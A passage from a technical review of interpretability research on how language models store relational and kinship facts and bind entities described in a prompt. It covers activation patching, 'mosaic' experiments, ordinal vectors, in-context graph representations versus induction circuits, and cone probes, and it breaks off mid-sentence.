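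Networks trained in the ordinary way learned much the same solution. With 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, they memorized every fact once the vectors had 128 dimensions. When Ravfogel and colleagues froze the subjects' vectors at random values and trained only the rest of the network, memorizing the facts for 16 relations required 512 dimensions. In the networks with trainable vectors, a separate linear map for each relation could recover the answers from the subjects' vectors almost perfectly.

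In the most convincing test, a trained network was frozen and made-up facts were written into the subjects' vectors. The MLP retrieved a substantial share of the new answers without any training on them. It could not have memorized these answers, so it must have learned how to select an answer.

When the vectors were too short, 78 to 84 percent of the errors were answers that fit the right subject but the wrong relation, compared with 0.37 percent expected by chance. In a family, this would mean naming Jacob's wife when asked for his mother.

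This kind of storage would also explain the reversal curse, since putting a code for Emily in her son Jacob's vector doesn't put a code for Jacob in hers. But the facts in these experiments were random, so the network had no rules to exploit, which Ravfogel and colleagues list as a limitation. Kinship has many such rules. For example, a network that stores Jacob's mother and her husband doesn't need to store his father separately.

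According to their theory, a network that composes two relations in one pass, as in "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", needs either an MLP large enough to act as a lookup table for every fact, or vectors with room for every two-step answer. With 16 relations, that is 256 answers per person. If the network can first write down who the wife is, it needs room only for the one-step answers, because it can then look up the mother from the wife's vector.

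Real language models show a weaker version of the pattern. Ravfogel and colleagues trained affine maps from the last token of a subject's name to the vector that the model uses to output the answer's first token. They tested five pretrained models on relations that included people's birthplaces and occupations. They scored the maps by mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 when the right answer comes first, one half when it comes second, and so on. For relations about people, the score averaged 0.44 at the input layer and 0.69 at the best layer. On T-REx, a benchmark compiled by humans, the right answer came first 53 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always giving the most common answer.

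These results extend those of Hernandez and colleagues, who had reported that such output vectors were not linearly readable. They also support Baek and colleagues' decision to record activations at the end of a person's name. For the pretrained models, however, Ravfogel and colleagues report only correlations.

Besides the vector at the name, a model needs information about which relation the question concerns. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, looked for that information just before the model produces the second name. One of their prompts showed a sentence about an actress with the names blanked out, and the model had to fill in that she was the mother of Tiger Shroff. They trained probes on four models with 1 to 8 billion weights to distinguish five relations, using five examples of each.

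The best input was the separate contribution of each attention head (an attention layer has many, working in parallel). It gave up to 91.09 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent by chance. The attention layer's combined output gave 86.79 percent in the same model. Accuracy fell to about 65 percent when the input was only what the heads fetched from the first person's name. So most of the information about the relation came from elsewhere in the prompt, which is unsurprising because the prompt contained the words "mother of".

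The probes chose among 16 relations, and their scores varied widely by relation. In the 8-billion-weight model, the F1 score (which accounts for both false alarms and misses) was 39.76 percent for "part of" and 99.24 percent for "constellation". Probes were less precise for relations with many possible answers and for those whose pairs tend to be linked in several ways. Kinship may be difficult for the first reason, since almost anyone can be somebody's child. Popovič and Färber caution that their method of tracing a prediction to particular heads explains the probe's decision, which may not reflect how the model itself works.

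### One fact, several ways to ask

A database stores a fact once, and every query reads the same entry. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether language models work the same way. If they do, a model that learns to answer an open question about France's capital should also get the multiple-choice version right, as long as it can already handle multiple-choice questions.

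Elhelo and colleagues tracked 230 facts across 105 checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-3-7B, asking about each fact in six formats. The prediction failed in 47.9 percent of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that could test it. In a 32-billion-parameter model, it failed in 50.3 percent.

Some of these failures occur because choosing an answer takes less knowledge than producing one. A model that picks "Paris" from a list may know too little to produce it, wherever that knowledge is stored. When the target format was not true-or-false questions, facts that a model could first recognize carried over to another format in 3 to 42 percent of cases, depending on the pair of formats, compared with 40 to 90 percent for facts that it could first produce.

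In their second experiment, they searched four models for small groups of attention heads and MLP neurons that mattered for one fact in one format. In OLMo-2-7B, on questions about official languages, disabling such a group reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29 to 89 percent. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8 percent. They designed the search to find groups with such specific effects, so the result shows that format-specific parts exist but not how much the formats share. They did not test kinship relations. Disabling a group reduced accuracy less when models could reason before answering, which suggests that models can retrieve a fact another way by reasoning.

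Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, more cleanly separated storing a fact from retrieving it. They trained two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, on 1,000 capitals of invented countries. The first copy's training data gave these facts as plain statements, and the second's gave them in five forms, including questions and dialogue. They then trained both copies in the same way on 1,000 new capitals, written only as statements.

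The two copies produced the new capitals with accuracies of 0.995 and 0.997 when given "The capital of X is". When given "- Capital of X:", a form that neither had seen, the first copy scored 0.000 and the second 0.977. The first copy still scored zero after four times as much training on the new facts.

Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the vector just before the answer. When they replaced that vector in the failing prompt with the one from the plain statement, accuracy rose from 0.000 to 0.963. The reverse replacement lowered it from 0.997 to 0.023. In the failing prompt, a vector from a statement about a different country worked almost as well (0.951), as did one from a statement about a currency (0.946). Much of the vector's effect is therefore unrelated to the particular capital. It depends heavily on how the question ends, so someone comparing recalled and stated families could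 easily mistake a difference in wording for a difference in how the model represents kinship.

The same vector also affects learning. In another run, Jang and colleagues kept the training sentences as plain statements but shifted the vector before each answer towards the one a differently worded request produces. After training they removed the shift, and the model's accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 0.943, compared with 0.024 for a model trained without the shift.

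## How a model holds a family described in the prompt

If a prompt reads "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", a model can't recall this family from training. It has to take the family from the sentence and store it in vectors that it computes before it reaches any question. These vectors must record which name fills which role, as well as which words occurred, because "Beth has daughter Alice" uses the same words as "Alice has daughter Beth" but reverses the relation. Researchers call this binding.

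A model might treat relations stated in the prompt like recalled ones. In the networks of Ravfogel and colleagues, a person's vector contained codes for that person's relatives, so a model might add a tag meaning "has mother Alice" to Beth's vectors. The tag would have to go on Beth's vectors because the model processes Alice's name before it reaches Beth's.

The model might instead represent a family without names (a woman, her daughter and that daughter's daughter) and separately record who fills each place. Qin and colleagues call the first idea attribute tagging and the second identity–structure binding. Either would let a model answer questions about Beth's mother correctly, so distinguishing them requires an experiment on the activations.

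### Building a mosaic

Qin and colleagues studied 11 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 series, ranging from about 600 million to 70 billion weights. They used 14 relational settings, including family trees, comparisons of age and height, genes that activate or repress each other, and equal variables. Every prompt stated two relations among three entities. Each condition had 50 trials, each with newly drawn names. Everyone in the family prompts was female, so the statements needed only the words "mother" and "daughter".

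Models with more than about ten billion weights reliably inferred unstated relations, such as who was whose grandmother, in most settings. They did this even when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so the inferences didn't depend on anything the models had learned about particular names.

The researchers then altered the models' activations. The vectors for the two statements form a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. The researchers recorded this grid for two prompts and built a "mosaic" by replacing some rows of one grid, the control, with rows from the other, the donor. They then asked a question while holding the mosaic fixed, so the model could retrieve information about the family only from the mosaic.

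This is activation patching applied to all layers of a token at once, which means that nobody has to know beforehand which layer matters.

### Swapping a name

In the first mosaic, the swap mentioned earlier, Qin and colleagues replaced Beth's vectors with Eve's from the donor prompt "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". They changed only the row for the first "Beth". Attribute tagging predicts that the model will name Daisy as Eve's mother, while identity–structure binding predicts that it will name Alice.

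Gemma-3-27B answered Alice, and it gave Daisy almost no more probability than it had before the swap. It also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although no prompt had ever put those two names together. When asked who Alice's daughter was, it divided its probability between Beth and Eve, as one would expect if both names now occupied the same place. (The second "Beth" in the prompt was still there.)

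The answers about Carol help narrow down what the nameless part of the grid records. It could record only the order of the tokens, in which case the mosaic amounts to "Alice has daughter Eve; Beth has daughter Carol". It could also record two separate mother–daughter pairs, connected only by the name Beth appearing in both, or a single family with three places.

| What the nameless part records | Eve's mother | Eve's daughter | Alice's granddaughter |
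|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the tokens | Alice | not determined | not determined |
| Two separate pairs | Alice | not determined | not determined |
| One family with three places | Alice | Carol | Carol |
| Gemma-3-27B's answers | Alice | Carol | Carol |

Only the single family fits. The pattern was similar in every setting and every model that could do the task.

Two more mosaics tested whether the model relied on token positions. In one, Qin and colleagues swapped the rows for Alice and Beth after the model had read the prompt, so that each row received the other's position signal. In the other, they inserted blank tokens before the statements, recorded Alice's vectors where Beth's name would normally have been, and did the reverse for Beth. If the model worked out the relation from token positions, it should have answered that Beth was Alice's mother. Its answers hardly changed in either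 test.

The swap rules out a tag that contains Daisy's name, but not one such as "daughter of the first person mentioned", which would point to Daisy in the donor prompt and to Alice in the mosaic. Because such a tag contains no name, the difference between it and a place in a structure is mostly a matter of wording.

### Name plus role

The next question is how a single row can hold both a name and a place in the family. The simplest answer is that the row is a sum:

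$$\mathbf{a}(n, s) \approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n) + \phi_{\text{role}}(s).$$

Here $n$ is the name, $s$ is the place it fills, and each $\phi$ is a pattern of activity that doesn't depend on the other. If this is right, moving someone from one place to another changes a row in the same way whoever that person is.

To test this, Qin and colleagues recorded one prompt with Daisy as the grandmother and another with Daisy as the granddaughter. Subtracting the first row for Daisy from the second cancels her name and leaves a "role-swap vector":

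$$\delta = \mathbf{a}(\text{Daisy}, \text{granddaughter}) - \mathbf{a}(\text{Daisy}, \text{grandmother}).$$

They added $\delta$ to Alice's row and subtracted it from Carol's. The sum predicts that this will swap the two women's roles, and the model did answer as if Carol were the grandmother and Alice the granddaughter.

This held across most settings and models. The exceptions were all in ordering tasks, and Qin and colleagues suspect that tokens after a name keep their own copy of its role, which the edit leaves unchanged.

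A constant offset was a poor way to represent "father" for recalled families because it would push siblings' vectors together. The role-swap vector avoids that problem because it moves the same person to another place in the family, rather than leading from one person to a relative. The relation between the places has to be represented some other way.

### Links or coordinates

The model has two natural ways to represent how the places are related. It could store each stated link separately, "Alice to Beth" and "Beth to Carol", and combine them only when a question requires it. Or it could give each woman a location as it reads, so that Carol's location already reflects that she is two generations below Alice. The cone embedding that the toy networks learned is a coordinate system of the second kind, since one can read ancestry from two people's points without tracing the steps between them.

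To distinguish these, Qin and colleagues used two prompts that differed only in the first link. The control was the usual family, in which Carol is Alice's granddaughter. The donor was "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", which makes Carol Alice's sister. They replaced the control's rows from the second "has daughter" through "Carol" with the donor's.

If those rows hold only the link from Beth to Carol, which is the same in both prompts, the replacement should change nothing and Carol should remain Alice's granddaughter. If the rows hold Carol's location in the family, she should become Alice's sister. The models generally gave the same answers as in the control, so they seem to rely mostly on separate links that they combine when needed.

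The exceptions were clearest in family trees. When Qin and colleagues swapped the control and the donor, Gemma-3-27B's answers to two of the four questions they report followed the donor's two-step relation, and its answer to a third followed the control. The edit also disrupted its answer to the fourth question, which was about Beth and Carol, although they are mother and daughter in both prompts.

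Coordinates that count generations from Alice explain this last result better than separate links do. In the donor prompt, Beth is one generation below Alice and Carol is two below. In the control, Beth is one generation above Alice. A mosaic that combines the donor's Carol with the control's Beth therefore places them three generations apart, which no longer fits a mother and her daughter.

Plots of Llama-3.1-70B's activations also suggest that the model keeps both kinds of information. Its vectors at the second relation word depended on both links, while those at the final name depended mainly on the latest link. Qin and colleagues don't know why a model relies on different kinds of information for different questions, but they suggest that patterns in the training data may matter. They also saw occasional shifts towards the donor in comparison tasks, but these were harder to interpret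 because the models answered unreliably.

The abstract's conclusion that models store relations "primarily" as pairwise links is therefore fair for the 14 settings overall but less secure for kinship. Each family also had only three people and two links, so a coordinate system would add little. A larger family would be a better test of whether models build one.

### A false memory that works in one direction

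At every layer, the model computes keys and values from each row of the grid, and later tokens use these rather than the row itself. The keys determine which earlier tokens a later token draws on, and the values are what it receives from them.

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model that represents the family without names has to get from the name Beth to her place in the family, then to her mother's place, and then to her mother's name. The first step needs keys that contain names and values that contain places, and the last step needs the reverse.

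Qin and colleagues tested this order by erasing names from parts of the memory. They replaced selected keys and values with averages over 100 prompts that had the same relations but different names, which removes the name and keeps the structure. The models still answered well when names survived only in the keys of the earlier layers and the values of the later ones. With the reverse arrangement they failed. (The dividing line was halfway through the layers in the Gemma and Llama models, but in the Qwen models it had to be two-thirds of the way.)

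They then erased more and more names, always choosing those whose loss seemed to matter least. In Gemma-3-27B, performance did not drop markedly until names remained in only about 200 keys and values, roughly 1 percent of the total.

With so few sites left, they could edit a single binding. At Alice's token, they replaced the values that led from her place to her name with the corresponding values for Daisy. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but when asked for Beth's mother, it now answered Daisy.

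No single family tree fits both answers, because the edit changed only one direction of the lookup between a name and its place. The model answers one question by using Alice's name to find her place, and the other by starting from Beth and retrieving the name at her mother's place. The result looks like the reversal curse, but the link between mother and daughter is intact.

The wording of the question changes which route matters. For yes-or-no questions, such as "Is Beth's mother Alice?", the model can find both women's places and compare them without retrieving a name. A pruned memory for these questions kept names in 143 keys and only 16 values. Editing the keys at Alice's token made the model answer yes when asked whether Beth's mother was Daisy and whether Daisy's daughter was Beth.

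The sparse set is enough for the model to answer, but the model doesn't depend on it alone. At some stages of pruning, the model could answer correctly using only the keys and values that Qin and colleagues had kept, or using only those they had erased. This redundancy probably explains why similar edits had unexpected effects in some other settings.

### Which fact a question is about

These experiments all changed the description of the family. A complementary approach is to keep the description fixed and examine the model's state after it reads the question. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) did this with lists of facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth". When the question switches from Petra to Freya, the model could represent the change as a new name or as a move from the first fact to the second.

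Let $h_\ell(C, q_p)$ be the residual stream at the last token of the prompt after layer $\ell$, where $C$ is the list of facts and $q_p$ is a question about the $p$-th fact. The ordinal vector from fact $p$ to fact $p'$ is the average change in this state when the question switches between them:

$$v_\ell^{\,p \to p'} = \mathbb{E}_C\left[h_\ell(C, q_{p'}) - h_\ell(C, q_p)\right].$$

The average covers many lists with different names and foods, so anything specific to Petra or buckwheat should largely cancel out. If something useful remains, adding it to the model's state after a question about a new list's first fact should make the model answer with the second fact.

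Zhou tested this on lists of four facts with new names and contents. The ordinal vector produced the intended answer in 84.1 percent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9 percent in Gemma-3-4B and 36.2 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Random directions of the same length did so in at most 0.01 percent. When the change of state came from the new list itself instead of an average over other lists, the rate was between 91.9 and 96.9 percent. The shared vector therefore captures most of the effect in Qwen and well under half of it in Llama.

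Random directions are a weak control, since most of them have no useful effect on a model. A stricter control used a vector computed from prompts that listed the names in the same order but stated no facts. With all vectors scaled to the same length, this control vector produced the intended answer in at most 3.9 percent of cases, while the ordinal vector did so in 71.3 percent of cases in Qwen, 41.7 percent in Gemma and 10.3 percent in Llama. So the ordinal vector doesn't simply encode the order of the names.

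A sentence with two subjects separates the order of facts from the order of names more sharply. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. After a question about someone in such a list, the model's state was usually closer to the average state for that person's fact than to the average state for their place among the names. This was true in 99.2 percent of cases in Qwen and 96.2 percent in each of the other two models. In Qwen, a vector chosen by the order of facts produced the intended answer 65.3 percent of the time, while one chosen by the order of names never did.

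Models appear to learn this early in training. In OLMo-2-7B after 5 billion tokens of training, changing the question moved the model's state in the same direction whichever fact came first, as if the named person determined the direction. By 42 billion tokens, swapping the order of the facts reversed the direction, although the model still answered only half of the questions correctly.

### Places in a family and places in a list

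Qin and colleagues found that token positions made little difference, while Zhou found that the model uses a fact's order in the list to find it when answering a question. These findings are compatible, since both count against raw token position as the explanation. When Zhou added filler text to separate order from distance, the vector in Qwen mostly followed the fact's place in the list, not how many tokens away it was. The main difference is that Qin and colleagues examined the stored family, while Zhou examined the question's pointer to a stored fact.

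Order of mention alone can't explain the mosaics. After the name swap, Eve appears only in the first fact, as a daughter, so a pointer to that fact leads back to Alice. To reach Carol, the model also needs a record that the daughter in the first fact is the mother in the second. Zhou's lists had no facts linked in this way, and Zhou names multi-step reasoning as future work.

However, the nameless places that Qin and colleagues found might themselves represent the order in which people are mentioned. Their prompts always stated the link between the first and second person before the link between the second and third, so "the woman in the middle" was always also "the second person mentioned". The role-swap vector came from moving Daisy from the first mention to the last, which changed both her role and her place in the order. The two position tests do not settle the matter either, because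 the blank tokens left the order of mention unchanged, and any ordinal label in a row would have moved with that row when the researchers swapped them.

To test whether Beth's vectors stand for her place in the family or her place in the list, one could state the same family in reverse order, as "Beth has daughter Carol; Alice has daughter Beth", and swap her vectors between the two versions. The swap should barely affect the model's answers if the vectors stand for her place in the family, but should make the model confuse her with someone else if they stand for her place in the list. Even in the second case, the link account could still be right, with each link connecting numbered people instead of generations.

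### Identifiers, cells and longer lists

Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that a model marks an entity and its attribute with matching abstract labels, called "binding IDs". The mosaic method builds on their interventions. In 2024, Dai and colleagues refined the idea into an "ordering ID", which depends on the order in which entities appear and determines which attribute the model binds to which entity.

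One label per person is not enough when a text gives several facts about each person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, therefore looked for two labels, one for the person and one for the relation. In one of their texts, Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In a table with a row for each person and a column for each relation, Berlin belongs in the cell in the second row and second column.

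Dai and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict the row and column numbers from the vector at each city in a middle layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct. It predicted both almost perfectly with only a few components. Plotted on the first two components, the vectors formed a rough grid. That is not very surprising, because the regression was trained to predict row and column numbers, so the interventions matter more. When they moved the vector for a city like Berlin around this plane, the model's score for the city was highest when the vector lay in the city's own cell and fell smoothly as it moved away. Disturbing all the vectors along the plane sharply lowered accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

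A table of cells fits a family only partly, because a person can need both a cell and a row. Beth fills the "daughter" cell in Alice's row and also needs her own row to list her daughter, whereas Berlin only fills a cell. The table would therefore still need the kind of link between Beth's two appearances that the mosaics revealed.

Labels based on order also become less reliable in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights and designed pairs of prompts in which three possible mechanisms would lead to different answers. Suppose the original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the second prompt Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copy the state at the end of the second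 prompt into the first:

- If the state holds a position, the model should answer "jam", because Ann was second in the other list and jam is second in this one.
- If it holds the name Ann, the answer should be "ale", which is what Ann loves here.
- If it points directly to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie".

In longer lists, with 20 groups of three linked items each, the model relied mainly on position for groups at the beginning and the end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20 percent of the model's behaviour, and names and direct pointers accounted for much of the rest. Many of the remaining errors landed on neighbours of the correct position, which suggests that the model represented position imprecisely. A simulation that combined all three mechanisms matched the model's output probabilities with 95 percent agreement. Zhou found that the states for later facts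 lay closer together than those for the first few, which may explain the imprecision.

A family of three takes two statements to describe, but the seven people around Henry VIII, with both parents of each child, take six. A model may therefore rely on names much more in a description of a real family than the mosaics suggest. The direct pointer also shows that the direction of a question still matters when a relation is in the prompt. In "Alice has daughter Beth", the model can add information about Alice to Beth's vectors but can't send information about Beth back to Alice's. To answer "Who has daughter Beth?", it therefore can't look for a vector at "Alice" that contains Beth's name, and must first get a pointer to Alice from later in the text.

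### Whether longer chains use more layers

If a model composes links only when it reaches the question, a longer chain should require more computation at that point. Transformers have a fixed number of layers, so the extra computation would have to happen in layers that shorter chains leave unused. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, using kinship stories of 2 to 10 steps. In a two-step story, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter".

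They first used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's vector into word probabilities as if it came from the final layer. In pretrained models of up to 14 billion weights, kin words became likely about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In several of the largest models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they answered poorly, so there was little to measure.

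Curth and colleagues then used activation patching to follow a single relation word through the layers. They took stories made up only of siblings, changed one "brother" to "father" or "uncle", and pasted vectors from the original story back in. Once pasting at the changed word no longer restores the original answer, the information has moved to later tokens, and once pasting at the last token does restore it, the information has arrived there. In longer stories, the information generally left the relation word at an earlier layer, so the models combined information over more layers. It also reached the last token earlier on average, but this second effect didn't recur in stories with a wider range of relations.

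This is limited support for the idea that the model combines links when it is asked the question. It is not obvious why a model that only stores links would move them earlier when the story is longer, unless it begins combining them as it reads.

Models that Curth and colleagues trained on the task clearly did begin early. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, replacing the names with "Person1", "Person2" and so on, in random order. Information about earlier relations then flowed into the vectors at later kin words before the model reached the question. This effect was strongest in models fine-tuned on all their weights. These models also took more layers to reach the right answer in longer stories, but they did worse on stories of 11 to 15 steps and lost their general language ability. Models fine-tuned only on their attention layers kept both that ability and their accuracy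 on the longer stories.

So transformers can combine family links while reading, and training on many stories that end in the same kind of question encourages this. This fits Qin and colleagues' suggestion that training data may explain why family trees depart from the pattern of separate links. But the patching results don't show what the later vectors contain. The vector at "sister" could hold a copy of an early link, to be combined later, or a new relation already formed from it, such as "daughter of Michael".

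## Whether the prompt's structure appears as a shape, and whether the model uses it

If a model combines family links while it reads the prompt, its vectors for the people could be arranged like the family tree, as they were in many of the toy networks. A researcher might see this arrangement in a plot, or train a probe to predict each person's place in the tree from their vector, but neither result would show that the model uses the arrangement to answer questions.

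Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, give an example from questions about the time between two dates. A probe could read the day of the year from one layer's activations, but removing the direction it found did not change the model's answers. Performance collapsed when they removed a different set of four directions at the same layer, which they had found using a method that searches for directions by their effect on the model's output. The angle between the two sets was about what one would expect between random directions.

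A failed intervention isn't conclusive either. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, a probe identified with 100 percent accuracy which task a prompt demonstrated, but replacing the activation at any one of the probed positions never transferred the task in any of the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B. The paper attributes this to the model spreading information about the task over many positions.

### Words on a grid

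The best-known pictures of a structure imposed by a prompt come from graphs, sets of items with links between some of them. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They linked each word to the words directly beside, above and below it, then took a random walk along the links. Llama-3.1-8B received only the resulting list of words and had to continue it with a word linked to the last one.

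Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over its appearances among the last 50 words, then plotted the averages on their first two principal components. After 1,400 words, the plot for layer 26 looked like the grid. They also measured how close linked words were, using the Dirichlet energy

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They took this as a sign that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions.

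Models learn the order of the days of the week in training, and their vectors for the days form a circle. In one variant, the prompt linked the days in a scrambled ring. At layer 21, the usual circle still filled the first two principal components and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth, so the same vectors contained the recalled order and the stated one in different directions. With enough context, the model's answers followed the scrambled ring, even though the usual order was more prominent in the vectors.

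To test whether the model was merely repeating neighbours it had seen, Park and colleagues compared it with two idealized memorizers. One is always right about a word after the word has appeared once, and the other after it has appeared twice. Neither matched the model, whose accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster. This rules out only perfect memorizers, because a model that copies unreliably could also improve gradually.

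### Copying as a rival explanation

Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that copying accounts for both the accuracy and the picture. An induction circuit has two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each token into the vector of the token after it. Induction heads use this information to find what followed earlier appearances of the current token. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. In a random walk, whatever followed a word is linked to it, so copying gives valid answers without any map of the links.

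To test this, Arditi switched off the 32 strongest induction heads of the model's 1,024 heads, and accuracy fell from about 90 percent to about 40 percent. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to about 30 percent, while switching off 32 other heads chosen at random left it at about 85 percent.

The effect on the picture was different. The grid survived the loss of the induction heads but not of the previous-token heads. Arditi suggests that this is because previous-token heads blend each word's vector with that of the word before it, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many appearances, the vector $u_i$ for word $i$ becomes roughly

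$$u_i' = u_i + \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j A_{ij}\,u_j,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of words linked to word $i$. The second term is the average of its neighbours' vectors. Arditi applied this formula once to 16 random vectors, and their first two principal components showed a clear grid.

A ring of ten words shows why this works. Random vectors vary about equally in every pattern around the ring. Blending each word's vector with its neighbours' multiplies the variance of a pattern that repeats $k$ times around the ring by $(1 + \cos(2\pi k/10))^2$. This factor is 3.3 for a pattern that goes round once, 1.7 for one that goes round twice, and 0 for one that alternates from word to word. The two patterns that go round once therefore become the first two principal components, and plotting the words along them draws the ring. Park and colleagues prove that minimizing the Dirichlet energy, while keeping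 the words distinct, puts the same patterns in those components. So the picture alone can't show whether the model inferred the graph or only blended neighbours.

Blending doesn't fully explain the grid, as Arditi acknowledges. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after many words. In the original plots, this delay can't come from averaging over more appearances of each word, because Park and colleagues always averaged over the last 50 words, in which each of the 16 words appears about three times. Something else must build up as the prompt gets longer.

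Arditi also cites Lepori and colleagues (2026), who found that models encode such graphs but are poor at using them for other spatial questions. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, that examples in the prompt can get a model to use them. If both are right, whether a model uses a graph it has encoded depends partly on how the question is asked.

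### Removing the grid and mixing two graphs

A more direct test is to remove the grid from the activations. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, repeated the experiment ten times with the same words in the same places and combined the main directions from all ten runs into a three-dimensional subspace. The table gives the share of probability the model assigned to valid next words.

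| What Ransome removed | Probability on valid words |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| Three random directions | 89.7% |
| The grid's three directions | 69.5% |
| 32 copying heads | 28% |
| The 32 heads and the grid's directions | 20% |

Chance is 18.8 percent, because each of the 16 words on the grid has three neighbours on average. Ransome concludes that the heads account for most of the model's performance and that using the geometry is a significant part of how they do it.

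The random control is weak, though, because removing three random directions out of 4,096 takes away less than 0.1 percent of a typical vector's squared length. The 16 words differ most along the grid's directions, so removing those makes the words harder to tell apart, which could also hurt an induction circuit that never uses a map. A fairer control would remove directions that distinguish the words equally well but don't form a grid. The test could also miss part of a real map. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* cautions that a single low-dimensional probe may not capture all the information about which words are linked.

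Ransome also found that when the same words were put in new places, the grid appeared in a barely related subspace. The model therefore doesn't seem to have one fixed plane for representing whatever graph the prompt describes.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave the same model a mix of walks on a grid and walks on a ring. When the two graphs used the same 16 words and contributed equally, both shapes appeared in the principal components. They describe the shapes as occupying perpendicular subspaces and argue that copying would have produced a single blend. But principal components are perpendicular by construction, and the researchers leave it to future work to measure how the subspaces line up with the two graphs. Their version of the Dirichlet energy should fall as linked words move together, but it rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the prompt grew, a change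 within the reported uncertainty.

They also intervened on the model with 200 pairs of prompts that ended in the same word, one following the grid and the other the ring. They copied the last token's vector from the grid prompt into the ring prompt and scored the result from 0 (the model still favours the ring's links) to 1 (it favours the grid's links as strongly as in the grid prompt). The score was 0.60 at layer 16 and 0.99 at layer 30 of 32. The high score at layer 30 is weak evidence about the mechanism, because so near the output the last token's vector mostly contains the prediction, however the model arrived at it. The patch also made the model favour grid links that had never appeared in the ring prompt. But those links could have appeared in the grid prompt, so copying within that prompt could also explain this result.

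Their steering experiment is more informative. They averaged the difference between grid and ring activations over 1,000 prompts of each kind and added a multiple of this vector to the last token's activation in new ring prompts. At the largest multiple, this moved the model's preference 45 percent of the way to the grid. Random vectors of the same length moved it 2 percent, and vectors computed with shuffled labels had almost no effect. The last token's activation therefore contains general information about which graph the prompt follows, and this information affects the model's answers. But the vector only distinguishes a grid from a ring, so the experiment doesn't show that the model represents where each word is in the graph. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model copies and infers the structure in parallel. That is plausible, but the evidence that the model uses the shape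 itself is still weak.

### From grids to family trees

Questions about ancestry are harder to answer by copying. If a prompt contains "Paul is a parent of John" and "John is a parent of Eric", neither statement names both Paul and Eric, so the model has to combine them to call Paul an ancestor of Eric. A correct answer still doesn't show that the model arranged the family as a tree, since it could have followed the links one at a time.

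Blending could also produce something like a family tree, because every statement puts a parent's name close to a child's. To control for this, a researcher could list the same pairs of names together without saying they are related, as in "Paul and John are on the list". If the tree still appears, it only reflects which names occurred together.

The order of the statements matters too. The example prompt in Baek and colleagues' 2024 paper begins with Paul, then John, then Eric, so it starts by moving down the generations. If a whole description introduces every ancestor before their descendants and finishes each branch before starting the next, the order in which names first appear is exactly one of the two coordinates of a cone embedding. A probe could then recover that coordinate from the order of mention. Shuffling the statements would prevent this.

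*H-Probes* (2026) trained probes on the activations of six models to read depth in a tree and the distance between two points in it. Depth and distance are enough to determine ancestry, because person A is an ancestor of person B exactly when B is deeper in the tree and the distance between them equals the difference in their depths. The plots show tree-like arrangements even for routes that double back, although several of the examples were selected for their quality. The paper also compares the effect of removing the probes' subspace with baseline removals at each layer.

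### The cone probe

*Investigating Representation Universality* applies this approach to families stated in a prompt. It trains a "cone probe" to find a tree-like subspace in the residual stream, then uses activation patching to check whether the subspace affects the model's answers. It reports validating the findings in five models. According to the institute's summary of the paper, the patched activations came from a different family tree, and the models' answers changed accordingly.

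In its simplest form, a cone probe is a linear map $W$ that takes each person's activation to a point in a plane, where one person should be another's ancestor if they are ahead in both coordinates. Such a probe can fit a single family too easily. In a family of fifteen, the activations are fifteen vectors of thousands of numbers each. Unless some of those vectors are linear combinations of the others, a linear map can send them to any fifteen points, including a perfect cone for a tree that the prompt never described. The probe therefore has to place people correctly in families it was not trained on. Ransome found that a grid's directions change with the arrangement of its words, which suggests that this could be difficult.

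Patching tests use as well as decoding. If $\Pi$ is the projection onto the probe's subspace, the researcher replaces the original activation $h$ with

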